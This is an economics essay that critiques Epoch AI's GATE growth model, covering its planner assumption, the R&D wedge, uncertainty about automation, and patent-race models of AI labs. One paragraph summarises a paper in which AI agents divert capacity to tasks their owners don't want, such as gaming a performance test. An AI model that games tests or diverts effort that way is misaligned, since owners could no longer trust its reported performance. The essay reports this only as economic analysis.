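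*GATE* also makes the stronger claim that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets turn out to be competitive. I expect markets for ordinary goods to meet this condition, but I doubt that markets for trained AI will.

If many firms sold the same abilities at the cost of running the chips, none would earn back its training costs. A planner needs no revenue, so it can train one model and let everyone use it.

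Real developers each train their own models. In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss what GATE leaves out by assuming a single planner. Benzell, who gave Epoch AI feedback on GATE while it was in progress, would divide its training figures by five because five leading labs duplicate each other's work. He suspects this might delay things by only a year. If effective compute grows at its recent rate of about 1.5 OOMs a year, the delay would be about half a year. Because the division is the same at every date, it would barely change how long takeoff lasts.

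Fradkin raises a different problem, that companies invest too little when they can't capture the gains. He guesses that this matters more than any extra spending caused by racing, but neither economist calculates the size of the two effects.

GATE has no wages, interest rates or other prices, which is a drawback because some prices reflect what people expect years ahead. If consumption were about to grow at 20% a year, households with the planner's preferences would refuse to lend at less than 34% interest. A market version of GATE would produce an interest rate for each year, which anyone could compare with bond yields long before the predicted boom.

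### What the default settings produce

Epoch AI published the main results in two instalments.

| Published | Result with default settings |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The planner immediately gives AI 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year |
| June 2025 | AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP |
| June 2025 | World output grows by 23% in 2027 |
| June 2025 | Growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year at around 50–70% |

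The world saves about 27% of its output, so AI would take nearly all the money that now goes into other investment. According to the March announcement of *GATE*, the planner moves substantial resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres well before AI produces much of value.

Epoch AI's announcement lists the 20% share among the model's unrealistic predictions, and Potlogea and Ho call growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely". Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at around one in a thousand. Benzell also tried the most pessimistic settings the online version allows and still got growth of 10% in 2030. That suggests the early boom comes from the model's structure, or from the ranges it allows for its settings, more than from any one default value.

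The result for 30% of tasks depends on how fast the world reaches that level of automation, as well as on what AI can do at that level. If AI supplies unlimited labour for 30% of tasks instead of 10%, and the people it displaces move to the remaining tasks, GATE's production function puts output 51% higher, before counting any growth in ordinary capital. That is growth of 23% a year if the increase takes two years, but about 4% a year if it takes ten. Slower investment would therefore produce much slower growth at the same level of automation.

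Potlogea and Ho nonetheless take the results as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. The potential gains are enormous compared with current budgets, which gives their view some support. But the planner chooses such a huge first-year budget partly because it is certain that full automation is possible and knows exactly what achieving it will take.

### How the two investment rules differ

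| | Davidson's model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What changes AI spending | AI reaching 6% of cognitive tasks, and growth in GWP | Anything that changes the expected costs or benefits of AI |
| Spending in the first year | Close to the actual level | Whatever the planner prefers |
| What limits it | Assumed growth rates and caps | World output, rising chip costs and diminishing returns to research |

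Investment in GATE and in Davidson's model responds differently when full automation becomes harder to reach. When a critic made it a thousand times harder in Davidson's model, the surge in investment came earlier. In GATE, the same change would delay the main payoff, giving the planner less reason to spend heavily at the start.

GATE and Davidson's model also differ in how quickly spending can rise. At the 22% a year that Davidson assumes after wake-up, world spending on computation would take about 22 years to grow from $200 billion to $25 trillion, ignoring any boost from automation. GATE's planner reaches $25 trillion in the first year, and its initial spending is a larger share of output than Davidson's caps ever allow.

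The difference is much smaller when measured in chips rather than dollars, because Davidson tried to leave price rises out of his growth rates, while GATE's dollar figures include a large premium for speed. Even if the whole $25 trillion went on chips, it would buy only a little over four times as many as $200 billion would. Chip purchases would grow that much in six or seven years on Davidson's schedule. In both models, supply is hard to expand, which Davidson accounts for by having spending grow more slowly and GATE by having the spending buy fewer chips.

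The planner raises AI spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion at once, so about 2.1 orders of magnitude of spending growth happen before AI has automated any new tasks. Spending is then 24% of world output, and that share could rise by at most another 0.6 orders of magnitude, even if people consumed nothing. Any further growth in spending has to come from growth in the economy. The early surge therefore does more to bring forward the arrival date than to shorten takeoff. By contrast, companies that held back until AI was visibly profitable would still have most of their spending growth ahead of them when takeoff began.

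## GATE's adjustments for market underinvestment and uncertainty

By the first welfare theorem, a market in which everyone pursues their own interests reaches the same result as a planner under certain conditions. Without this theorem, there would be little reason to treat the choices of GATE's planner as a forecast of what companies will do.

The theorem requires complete markets, where people can trade everything they care about, including loans and insurance. It also requires that every firm be too small to move prices and that nobody's choices help or harm others without payment. Under these conditions, the market equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Since GATE has only one representative household, an efficient outcome is the best one for that household, which is what the planner chooses.

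In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub names research as the exception because its benefits reach people who didn't pay for it. He adds that the theorem could cover research too if markets for intellectual property rewarded it fully.

### One investment decision

Suppose the world is deciding how much to invest in AI this year, and that the investment produces services next year according to this made-up curve:

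value of the last $1 billion invested = $1.09 billion × √(100 / total investment in $ billions)

Returns diminish, so investing four times as much halves the value of the last dollar. The planner invests until

value of the last dollar = u′(today) / (d × u′(next year))

where u′ is the utility of one more dollar of consumption and d is the discount on next year's utility. If consumption grows at 3% a year, GATE's planner requires a return of about 9%. The right-hand side is then 1.09, and the planner stops at $100 billion.

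In a market, each firm borrows at the going interest rate and invests until its last dollar returns 1 + the interest rate. Households lend until 1 + the interest rate equals the right-hand side of the planner's condition. The interest rate therefore settles at 9%, and firms invest $100 billion, the same amount as the planner, without knowing households' preferences.

This match depends on each firm earning exactly what its last dollar of investment is worth to society. The table shows what happens on the same curve when firms earn more or less.

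| Who invests | Earnings on the last dollar, relative to its value to society | Total investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A planner, or many small firms that capture the full value | 1 | 100 |
| Many small firms that lose half the value to spillovers | 0.5 | 25 |
| One firm that sells all the services | 0.5 | 25 |
| Five equal firms that each hold back to keep prices up | 0.9 | 81 |
| Many firms, one of which will win the whole market | 2 | 400 |

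A single seller invests less than the planner to avoid the loss from pushing down its own prices. Each of five sellers bears only a fifth of that loss, so their combined investment is much closer to the planner's.

In the last row, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the winner collects everything the investment is worth. An extra dollar then earns the average value of all the dollars invested, which on this curve is twice the value of the last dollar. Most of the firm's gain comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning. At $400 billion, the firms' total spending equals the value of the prize.

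Spillovers and market power therefore push investment below the planner's level, while a winner-take-all contest pushes it above. AI companies face all three at once, so we can't tell from theory alone whether GATE's planner invests more or less than they will.

### The R&D wedge

GATE has an optional correction for research spillovers called the R&D wedge, written ξ. With the wedge switched on, the planner makes its plan as if only 1/ξ of research spending had any effect. Leaving aside the limits on how far technology can improve, the planner believes that:

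growth in efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending / ξ)^λ

The decision to spend more depends on how much extra progress another dollar seems to buy. Differentiating with respect to research spending gives:

perceived return = λ × θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending / ξ)^(λ − 1) × 1/ξ

= ξ^(−λ) × true return

The first line ends in 1/ξ because the planner thinks each extra dollar adds only 1/ξ of a dollar to effective spending. Since λ is 0.14, a wedge of 10 cuts the perceived return by only 28%.

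The formula in Epoch AI's documentation for GATE leaves out that 1/ξ. With the formula as printed, a wedge of 10 would make another dollar of research look about seven times more productive, the opposite of the intended effect. The mistake has been there since the model's release in March 2025 and was still there in December 2026. It is probably only a misprint, because the program simulates the economy and measures how small changes in the plan affect welfare, so it doesn't need a separate formula for the return.

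A more serious problem is that the exponent makes the wedge easy to misread. A wedge of 10 lowers a firm's return by 28%, whereas a firm that captured only a tenth of the value of its research would lose 90% of its return. The next table converts each wedge into the captured share that would lower the return by the same amount.

| R&D wedge (ξ) | Equivalent captured share |
|---|---|
| 2, the lowest setting | 91% |
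| 8, the default when the wedge is on | 75% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20, the highest setting | 66% |
| 141 | 50% |
| 14 million | 10% |

So even GATE's strongest setting represents firms that capture about two thirds of the value of their research.

The wedge also works by making the planner underestimate how much research will achieve. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects the initial $100 billion of hardware research to improve chips by 20% a year instead of 27.5%, and the initial software budget to improve algorithms by 51% instead of 70%. But a real company that captures little of the value of its research can expect rapid progress, much of it from rivals' discoveries that it will use for free, and still decide not to pay for more research.

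Epoch AI has given conflicting accounts of what happens after the planner makes its plan. In one, the program carries out the plan with the true returns to research, so technology improves faster than the planner expected, but the planner never revises its decisions. According to Epoch AI's documentation, however, the wedge lowers the actual returns as well as those the planner expects.

If the value of better technology stays the same, a wedge of 10 leads the planner to cut research spending by 31%. Under the first account, this slows progress by only 5%, because progress responds weakly to spending. Under the second, progress slows by 31%, mostly because research has become less productive rather than because of underinvestment.

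### Uncertainty about how far automation can go

A second optional setting makes GATE's planner unsure whether AI will ever be able to do every task. The user specifies several curves linking training computation to the share of tasks AI can do, and sets the probability the planner assigns to each. The curves are identical at first, but only one reaches the highest level of automation, while the others flatten out below it.

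In the simulation, AI always follows the highest curve. Once AI passes the level at which another curve flattens, the planner rules that curve out and updates its probabilities. The planner knows it will learn this way, so it prepares a separate plan for each possible discovery.

Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches 100%. Once AI automates more than half of all tasks, the first possibility is ruled out, and the example splits its 50% equally between the other two, giving 55% and 45%. They should instead rise in proportion, to 60% and 40%, as they do in GATE's equations. The example therefore makes the planner slightly too optimistic about full automation.

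The uncertainty setting covers only some of a real investor's worries. The planner may doubt whether AI can do 80% of tasks but knows exactly how much training computation that would take, because all the curves require the same amount to reach a given level of automation. AI always follows the highest curve, so it can only do better than the planner expected, and no run includes a bust in which companies spend heavily, AI stalls, and investment collapses.

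### What the experiments found

Potlogea and Ho tested the wedge and the uncertainty setting, then added a third option that prevents people from moving to new tasks when AI automates their old ones.

| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | AI investment in 2025 is 24% of GWP |
| Wedge of 10 | Investment in 2025 barely changes |
| Wedge of 10, and a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | Investment in 2025 falls to about 15% of GWP |
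| Both of these, and no movement of workers between tasks | World output grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks |

With all three settings on, growth still passes 30% a year around the time of full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12% with the fastest growth East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century.

A 50% chance of failure reduces investment by only about three eighths, partly because AI that never automated more than 30% of tasks would still raise output by about half.

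The cut also reduces chip purchases by much less than it reduces spending. Because GATE's adjustment costs are steep, spending 15% of GWP instead of 24% would buy only about 12% fewer chips, even if all the money went on chips. The uncertainty setting therefore makes the planner's budget look more realistic without slowing the growth of computing power much.

The restriction on moving workers probably accounts for much of the difference between 12% growth and the faster growth in the default run. If AI provides unlimited labour for 40% of tasks instead of 10%, output rises by 95% when displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, but by only 50% when they can't. Uncertainty has a smaller direct effect, because it ends when AI passes 30% of tasks and only the curve leading to full automation is left. By 40%, it affects growth only through the investments the planner made earlier.

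Uncertainty also changes when the planner spends. With GATE's default values, AI reaches 30% of tasks only after the training total has grown nearly 5,000-fold, so the planner must fund all of that growth while it still thinks full automation may be impossible. Once it learns that full automation is possible, it has reason to invest more. This shifts some spending growth from before takeoff to after it begins, which delays the arrival date but could shorten takeoff slightly. A rise from 15% to 24% of GWP would add 0.2 orders of magnitude to spending, and less than that to the number of chips.

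### Why the wedge makes so little difference

Potlogea and Ho take the first experiment as a sign that spillovers don't fully explain why actual AI spending is so far below the planner's. An alternative is that the wedge applies to research but not to chips, which could make up most of the budget.

A rough calculation can test this. The table shows how total AI investment would fall from 24% of GWP if firms captured less of the value. The calculation assumes that the planner divides its 2025 budget in the same proportions as GATE's starting budgets, with about a third going to research, and that the value of better technology and of an extra chip stays the same.

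| Captured share | Applied to research only | Applied to research and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (a wedge of 10) | 21.5% of GWP | 16% of GWP |
| 10% | 16.5% of GWP | 1.3% of GWP |

The top left figure corresponds to the actual experiment. The reported change was even smaller, so research probably receives less than a third of the planner's budget. The explanation about chips is therefore right but incomplete, because the wedge of 10 also has much less effect than its size suggests. Correcting both problems removes about 95% of the budget, but correcting only one leaves it very large.

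Firms surely capture more than a tenth of the value of chips they use to serve paying customers. But in GATE, chips bought in 2025 are valuable mainly because they add to the training total and make later chips cheaper. A company would share both benefits with its rivals, so there is a good case for a wedge on early chip purchases, though nobody knows how large it should be. The experiment does not rule out spillovers as the main reason for the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending.

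In another review of the model, Ryan Greenblatt points out that GATE doesn't account for the computation that companies use for research experiments. He thinks this takes more computation than either training or work for customers. If he is right, a large part of what real companies spend on chips is research spending that the wedge doesn't cover.

### Races and unpriced harms

In a review for Epoch AI, Golub recommends making more use of wedges, the economists' term for anything that separates the return an investor sees from the return to society, including taxes and subsidies. He thinks wedges are easy to add to a model like GATE and expects they could change the timing of automation considerably, because investment in one year affects what is possible in later years. They would also let users study policies such as subsidies for making human workers more productive relative to AI.

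Golub suggests that markets in which the winner takes most of the profit could act like a subsidy for research, since firms would overspend early to improve their claim on later monopoly profits. In principle, the R&D wedge could represent this with a value below 1. But because of the exponent, doubling the perceived return, as in the winner-take-all row of the earlier example, would require a wedge of about 0.007, and GATE doesn't allow values below 2.

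He also questions whether the market does too little AI research. Companies ignore some of the harm their technology could do as well as some of the good, so slower development might be better for society. This is a fair criticism of using GATE's planner as an ideal, because the planner is designed to maximize only consumption, and one that also accounted for these harms would choose a different level of spending. The criticism matters less when the planner is used as a forecast, because harms that companies ignore don't change what they spend.

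### What a single planner leaves out

Wedges can change how much the planner invests, but GATE still models a single investor rather than several firms. Suppose spillovers halved firms' return on research while a race doubled it. The two effects would cancel, and the firms would spend as much in total as the planner. But some of their spending would go to the duplicated training that Benzell describes, which a single planner avoids. AI could therefore improve more slowly than GATE projected even if its projection of total spending were correct.

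Rivals also respond to each other. If one of five leading companies ran out of money, the other four might spend less because they faced less competition, or spend more because they had a better chance of winning. A wedge is a number the user sets at the start, so it would stay the same in either case.

A company can also limit the use of what it builds, by keeping its best system for its own research or by charging a high price. GATE's planner instead runs each new system wherever the benefits exceed the cost of the computation. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that leaving out market power may make the digital workforce grow too quickly. But a company that can charge high prices also captures more of the value of its research, which gives it more reason to invest. Representing both effects would take at least two wedges, one that discouraged the use of AI and another that encouraged research,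 and both would have to change whenever the company changed its prices.

With enough wedges, each varying over time, a modeller could make the planner's spending follow almost any path that competing firms might produce. But to choose their values, the modeller would first have to work out what the firms would do.

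## Market and planner research spending in growth theory

To work out what profit-seeking firms would do, growth economists usually write down one economy, solve it once for a planner and once for a market, and compare the amount of research in the two solutions. Technology and people's preferences are the same in both, so any difference comes from who makes the decisions.

Most of these models descend from one that Paul Romer published in 1990. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) sets out a general version. Ideas differ from other goods because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second chip factory needs its own machines and engineers, but it can use the same chip design as the first.

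This rules out perfect competition. If a firm pays its workers and the owners of its machines what the last unit of each adds to output, those payments use up all its revenue, leaving nothing for whoever invented the design. Romer's solution was a patent that never expires. The inventor of a new type of machine becomes its only seller and charges more than it costs to make, and the expected profit pays for the research.

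### The two formulas

In Jones's model, progress follows this equation:

new ideas per year = constant × (researchers)^λ × (existing ideas)^ψ

The exponent λ has the same role as in GATE. If ψ is positive, existing ideas make new ones easier to find. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easiest ideas, and each discovery makes the next one harder. (GATE's φ equals 1 − ψ.)

The planner and the market both move people into research until the last person adds as much value there as in making goods, but they count that value differently. When everything grows at a steady rate, the results are:

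planner: researchers ÷ other workers = B × λ × g / (d + g − ψg)

market: researchers ÷ other workers = B × κ × g / (d + g)

Here g is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, d is the interest rate minus the growth rate of output, and κ is the captured share. B is the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output, divided by the share of output paid to the workers who make goods. Dividing by d + g converts a yearly value into a value today. The divisor includes g because each idea accounts for a smaller share of output as new ones arrive.

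Suppose B, κ and ψ are all 0.5, λ is 0.75, ideas grow at 1.5% a year and d is 5.25%. The planner then puts 8.6% of workers into research, compared with 5.3% under the market.

Both economies still grow at the same rate in the long run, because in this model that rate depends only on population growth and the technology, but the market economy has fewer ideas at any given date. If the same were true of a takeoff, too little research would delay the arrival date without changing takeoff duration. But growth during a takeoff is far from steady, and Jones notes that the market version has no general solution away from a steady path. Even on a steady path, it takes about twenty equations to define the market's behaviour.

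### Four distortions

| What firms do | Usual effect on research | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture only part of an idea's value | Too little | × 0.50 |
| Ignore the help their ideas give later researchers | Too little | × 0.89 |
| Ignore duplicated effort | Too much | × 1.33 |
| Take profits from rivals | Too much | Not in Jones's model |

The three numbers multiply to 0.59, so the market has 59% as many researchers per worker as the planner.

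A company that charges everyone the same price captures only part of an idea's value, because some customers would have paid more. Someone who values an AI service at $100 and buys it for $20 keeps $80 of the benefit. The high price that funds research also discourages people from buying the product. In Jones's model, the share of output that the market invests in machines is only κ times the planner's share. Large profit margins on AI chips would have a similar effect, which is another reason to apply a wedge to chips as well as research.

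Knowledge spillovers lead to too little research only if ψ is positive. If discoveries mainly use up the easy ideas, firms ignore the harm to later researchers and do too much research.

The parameter λ represents duplication in research. In the example, doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.7 times as many ideas, because some of them make the same discoveries. Each firm is too small to notice its effect on the others, so it expects doubling its researchers to double its ideas.

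Business stealing is central to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), in which each innovation replaces an existing product with a better version. Suppose the leading product earns $10 billion a year, and a rival could earn $11 billion with a version that is 10% better. Society would gain only $1 billion a year, ignoring any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay, because the rival's other $10 billion would come from the earnings of the product it replaced.

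The rival will lose its profits when somebody improves on its product in turn, while society keeps the improvement, because the next version builds on it. At an interest rate of 9%, a permanent gain of $1 billion a year is worth $11.1 billion today. The value to the rival depends on how long it expects to lead:

| Average time in the lead | Value to the rival today ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Three years | 26.0 |
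| One year | 10.1 |
| Six months | 5.3 |

Business stealing therefore makes this research too attractive if the winner expects to lead for more than about 13 months. With a shorter lead, the rival's reward is smaller than society's gain, even though most of its profit is taken from another firm. AI developers often lose their lead within months, so business stealing may raise their research spending less than expected.

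### How much research would be best

Because the distortions work in both directions, only evidence can show whether the market spends too little or too much on research. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) provides a way to estimate this without modelling the market.

In one thought experiment, society consumes one dollar less this year and spends it on research. Next year, it cuts research by just enough to return the stock of ideas to its original path. The return on the dollar is all the extra consumption this allows next year. Patents, taxes and competition affect how much research firms do, but not what an extra dollar of research would achieve, so the calculation can leave them out.

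Jones and Williams estimated the return on research from studies that compared industries' productivity growth with their research spending. In those studies, published between 1980 and 1995, the return averaged about 28% a year within the industry that did the research. It was nearly 100% when the studies also counted gains in industries that bought the resulting products.

These studies leave out the effect of new ideas on later research, and they also ignore changes in the cost of finding ideas. Jones and Williams show that the two omissions nearly cancel. The true return is slightly higher than the estimate, by at most the growth rate of the economy. They then calculate how far spending falls short:

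optimal research ÷ actual research = estimated return / (interest rate − (1 − λ) × output growth)

If the return to research is 28% to 30% and the interest rate is 7%, the average real return on US stocks over the previous century, optimal research spending is about four times actual spending. Jones and Williams call this conservative, partly because they use the lower estimates of the return and partly because they leave out the subtraction, which would raise the ratio. The journal version, Jones and Williams (1998), gives a wider range of at least two to four times. The ratio falls as the interest rate rises. It would be about three at 9%, the rate GATE's planner requires when consumption grows at 3% a year, and about two at 14%.

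Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, checked the result in a model with all four distortions and realistic parameter values. The market usually did too little research, and did too much only when duplication was strong and the interest rate was high. A high interest rate matters because it reduces the present value of the help that ideas give later researchers, so the planner has less reason to do extra research.

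Both conditions could hold in an AI boom. GATE's λ of 0.14 implies very strong duplication, if it measures duplication, and its planner requires a return of 34% when consumption per person grows at 20% a year. The interest rate rises by more than output growth does, so the gap between them widens from about 6 percentage points to about 14.

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compare the total benefits of innovation with its total cost. They find that the benefits are many times the cost, even on conservative assumptions. They also report that industry studies and growth models typically agree that the returns to society are large.

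However, the average return doesn't show whether society should do more research, because an extra dollar earns less than the average dollar. With a λ of 0.14, it earns only 14% as much, so research could return an average of $7 per dollar spent while an extra dollar would only roughly break even.

### What this means for GATE's R&D wedge

If the best level of research is four times the actual level, the wedge ξ must be much larger than 4, because λ weakens its effect. The next table shows how much more GATE's planner would spend on research without the wedge than with it, if the value of better technology stayed the same.

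| R&D wedge (ξ) | Spending without the wedge ÷ spending with it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 8, the default when the wedge is on | 1.4 |
| 20, the highest setting | 1.6 |
| 71 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 4 |

Matching Jones and Williams's published range would require a wedge between 71 and 5,000, far above GATE's highest setting. So if AI research resembles research in general, Epoch AI's experiments with the wedge understated how much the market underinvests.

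GATE's research equation gives a reason to doubt that AI research resembles it. In Jones's market, small firms ignore λ and expect progress in proportion to their spending. With a λ of 0.14, each firm would think an extra dollar seven times as productive as it is for the industry as a whole. According to Jones's formulas with GATE's starting values, the market would do more research than the planner once firms captured a little under 40% of the value of software research, or a little under 60% for hardware. GATE's limits on technology would lower both thresholds. These estimates are rough because the formulas assume steady growth, but they mean that the right wedge could be below 1.

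Whether the market overspends on research depends largely on why λ is so low. If companies repeat each other's experiments, each ignores part of the waste, and the market overspends. If each company runs out of good experiments to try, it takes that into account and spends less. Epoch AI's figure also assumes that doubling a research budget buys only about 27% more research labour. If that is because a bigger total budget raises salaries, a small firm that can hire at the going rate would ignore its effect on salaries too.

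The few companies that lead AI development are not small, however. A company that did all the industry's research would see the true return on its last dollar. One of five equal companies would still see nearly six times the true return if λ were 0.14 and each company's share of the discoveries matched its share of the spending. Having only five developers would therefore do little to prevent duplication.

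AI methods spread quickly, which has the opposite effect. When a developer publishes a technique or loses the researchers who invented it, rivals can use it without paying, match the improved product and force down its price, so the captured share falls. The 28% average return comes mostly from industries where rivals probably took longer to catch up, so a developer whose advantage lasts six months may capture far less than the firms in those studies did.

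The social return can also differ widely between kinds of AI research. If the world's AI chips do work worth $200 billion a year, GATE's equation and starting budgets imply that another $1 billion of software research would raise the value of that work by nearly $4 billion a year. Another $1 billion of hardware research would add less than $0.1 billion a year once the better chips had replaced the old ones, though the gain would grow with chip sales. The software figure is probably too high because, as Greenblatt observed, GATE leaves out the computation that companies use for experiments. Even so, a single wedge taken from an economy-wide average would not fit both kinds of research.

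### Two AI models with price-taking markets

Market models of AI can also compare planner and market on decisions other than how much to spend on research. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies where capital goes. In its model, AI gets better at a task the more of it the economy does, because the work generates training data. All producers share the data for free, so none considers how its own data will help the others later. Total capital is fixed, and producers rent it for the tasks that are most profitable today.

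To compare the market with a planner, Farboodi and colleagues use a simplified economy with no workers and two groups of tasks, one of which starts with more data. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can use more of one group's output to make up for having less of the other's. The result changes at a threshold elasticity that depends on how much data helps. If doubling the data makes capital 15% more productive, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the threshold is 5.

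Above the threshold, the planner gives the data-rich tasks more capital than the market does, because the economy can manage with less of the other tasks. Below it, the planner favours the data-poor tasks, accepting lower output now to relieve a bottleneck sooner.

If the elasticity is below 1, the ranking can later reverse, with the planner giving the data-poor tasks less capital than the market does. The planner's early investment has made those tasks more productive, and when tasks are hard to substitute, more productive tasks need less capital.

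When Farboodi and colleagues add workers to simulations below the threshold, the planner also automates work faster than the market. If the market neglects tasks with little data, takeoff may last longer than a planner model projects, because AI would take longer to get from the easy tasks to the last ones. GATE can't show this delay because it ranks tasks only by the computation they require.

Another version of the model lets households save, so capital can grow. Their saving follows the same rule as GATE's required return, except that households respond to a market interest rate. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, even though extra data brings diminishing returns. The interest rate doesn't include the value of the data that households' investment will generate for everyone, so they have reason to save less than a planner would.

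*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models a market in which each owner decides how much AI capacity to build. Owners consider the profit that extra capacity will bring, while taking wages and the economy's overall level of risk as given. They also know that their AI agents will divert some of the capacity to tasks the owners don't want, such as gaming a performance test. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

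With one sector, the market can build too much. Extra capacity raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents everywhere to divert more. That increases the risk of the common loss, which makes useful work even less rewarding to the agents. Each owner is too small to take these effects into account.

With two sectors, the market can build too little AI capacity. In the paper's example, one sector makes software and the other makes consumer devices. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the software agents do more useful work. This can reduce total diversion, even though the device agents divert more. The effect disappears if people can easily substitute one product for the other.

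In another version, households build up AI capacity over many years by saving, which is closer to what would happen in a takeoff. The paper does not settle whether they would build too much.

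## Firms racing for a prize, worked through with numbers

When a handful of firms are after the same breakthrough, economists usually analyse their investment as a patent race. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, built early versions. In these models, several firms pay for research, the first to succeed takes a prize of known value, and the others get nothing. Spending more makes early success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The prize could be a patent, or the profit from being first to sell AI that can do most jobs, if customers then had little reason to buy from anyone else.

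In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), Lee and Wilde's reformulation of that model, firms pay as they go until one of them wins. The example below uses running costs first and covers up-front costs later.

### What a lab chooses and what a planner chooses

Suppose n identical AI labs are racing. Each picks a yearly success rate h and keeps to it. At h = 0.1, a lab working alone would succeed after 10 years on average. Research at rate h costs h²/a² per year, so doubling h quadruples the yearly cost, while raising a lowers it. The first success is worth V, and r is the discount rate.

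If the rivals' success rates add up to H, a lab's expected payoff is:

payoff = (hV − h²/a²) / (r + h + H)

The numerator is the lab's expected gain from a year of racing, which is the chance h of winning times the prize V, minus the cost of research. Dividing by r + h + H turns this into a present value, because the lab discounts later years and the race stops as soon as anyone succeeds. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) uses the same formula for two firms.

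The lab raises h until extra speed no longer improves its payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

(V − 2h/a²)(r + h + H) = hV − h²/a²

Since the labs are identical, H = (n − 1)h. Substituting this, multiplying by a² and collecting terms gives the condition for a strategic equilibrium:

(2n − 1)h² + (2r − (n − 1)a²V)h − a²rV = 0

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives this condition for the case a² = 2.

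A planner who runs all n labs doesn't care which one wins. It maximises their combined payoff, n(hV − h²/a²) / (r + nh), which requires:

(V − 2h/a²)(r + nh) = n(hV − h²/a²)

The same steps then give:

nh² + 2rh − a²rV = 0

Before simplification, the two conditions differ only in the n on the right-hand side. When a lab speeds up, the others become less likely to collect the prize, and the planner subtracts that loss while a competing lab ignores it.

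### Two labs racing for the full prize

This example uses r = 0.05 and a²V = 0.4. For two labs, the planner's condition becomes 2h² + 0.1h − 0.02 = 0 and the rivals' becomes 3h² − 0.3h − 0.02 = 0. These values determine the speeds but not the dollar amounts, so the example also assumes that V is $1 trillion.

| | Success rate per lab | Yearly spending per lab | Expected wait | Value of the prize minus research costs, in today's money |
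|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab that captures everything | 0.100 | $25 billion | 10 years | $500 billion |
| Two labs under a planner | 0.078 | $15 billion | 6.4 years | $610 billion |
| Two rivals | 0.146 | $53 billion | 3.4 years | $543 billion |

With two labs, the planner spends less on each than it would on a single lab, because two moderate efforts achieve more than one big one. When the labs compete, each spends about 3.5 times as much a year as the planner would give it, but the race ends sooner, so expected total spending is only 1.9 times the planner's. The overspending reduces the net value to society by about 11%, though two rivals still do better than a single lab. Loury, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, also found that competition in research can raise spending above the best level for society. Grossman and Shapiro show that firms overspend whenever the winner's reward equals the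 value to society and each firm speeds up in response to the other.

The gap depends heavily on the discount rate. The planner hurries only because it discounts the future, so at a rate of zero it would work as slowly as possible. Two rivals would still finish in an average of 3.8 years, because each is trying to get there before the other. At higher rates, the planner catches up with them:

| Discount rate | Expected wait, planner | Expected wait, two rivals |
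|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 9% | 5.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 34% | 3.5 years | 2.9 years |

The last two rates are the returns that GATE's planner requires when consumption per person grows at 3% and 20% a year. If V stays the same, racing makes much less difference in an economy that is already growing fast.

### When the winner keeps only part of the value

So far the winner has collected the full value of its success to society, V. If it instead collects a share s of that value, called the captured share, and customers get the rest, then sV replaces V in the rivals' condition. The planner's condition doesn't change.

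| Captured share | Yearly spending per rival | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $53 billion | 3.4 years |
| 75% | $31 billion | 4.5 years |
| 51% | $15 billion | 6.4 years |
| 25% | $4 billion | 12.2 years |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | 28 years |

Rivalry speeds the labs up, but capturing only part of the value they create slows them down. The two effects cancel when labs capture about 51% of that value, and the rivals then behave exactly as the planner would want. Below that share, they are too slow even though they are racing. Economy-wide evidence of underinvestment in research suggests that incomplete capture usually has the larger effect, but it doesn't settle whether this holds for AI.

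The 51% break-even share is specific to this example. With three labs it is 39%, and with five it is 30%, because more rivals give each lab a stronger incentive to hurry. The share rises from 51% to 61% at a discount rate of 9%, and to 81% at 34%. It also depends on how hard the breakthrough is. If speed cost a tenth as much, the break-even share would be 21%, and if it cost ten times as much, the share would be 86%. Fixed wedges in GATE would therefore become inaccurate as AI gets closer and interest rates rise.

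### Up-front costs, running costs and the number of labs

Loury found that each firm spends less as more rivals join, although the first success still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde found that each firm spends more as rivals join. The next table shows both results for a fully captured prize, with up-front costs set so that a lone lab again takes 10 years.

| Labs | Running costs: spending per lab | Running costs: wait | Up-front costs: spending per lab | Up-front costs: wait |
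|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $53 billion a year | 3.4 years | $120 billion once | 4.8 years |
| 3 | $68 billion a year | 2.0 years | $102 billion once | 3.5 years |
| 5 | $80 billion a year | 1.1 years | $73 billion once | 2.5 years |

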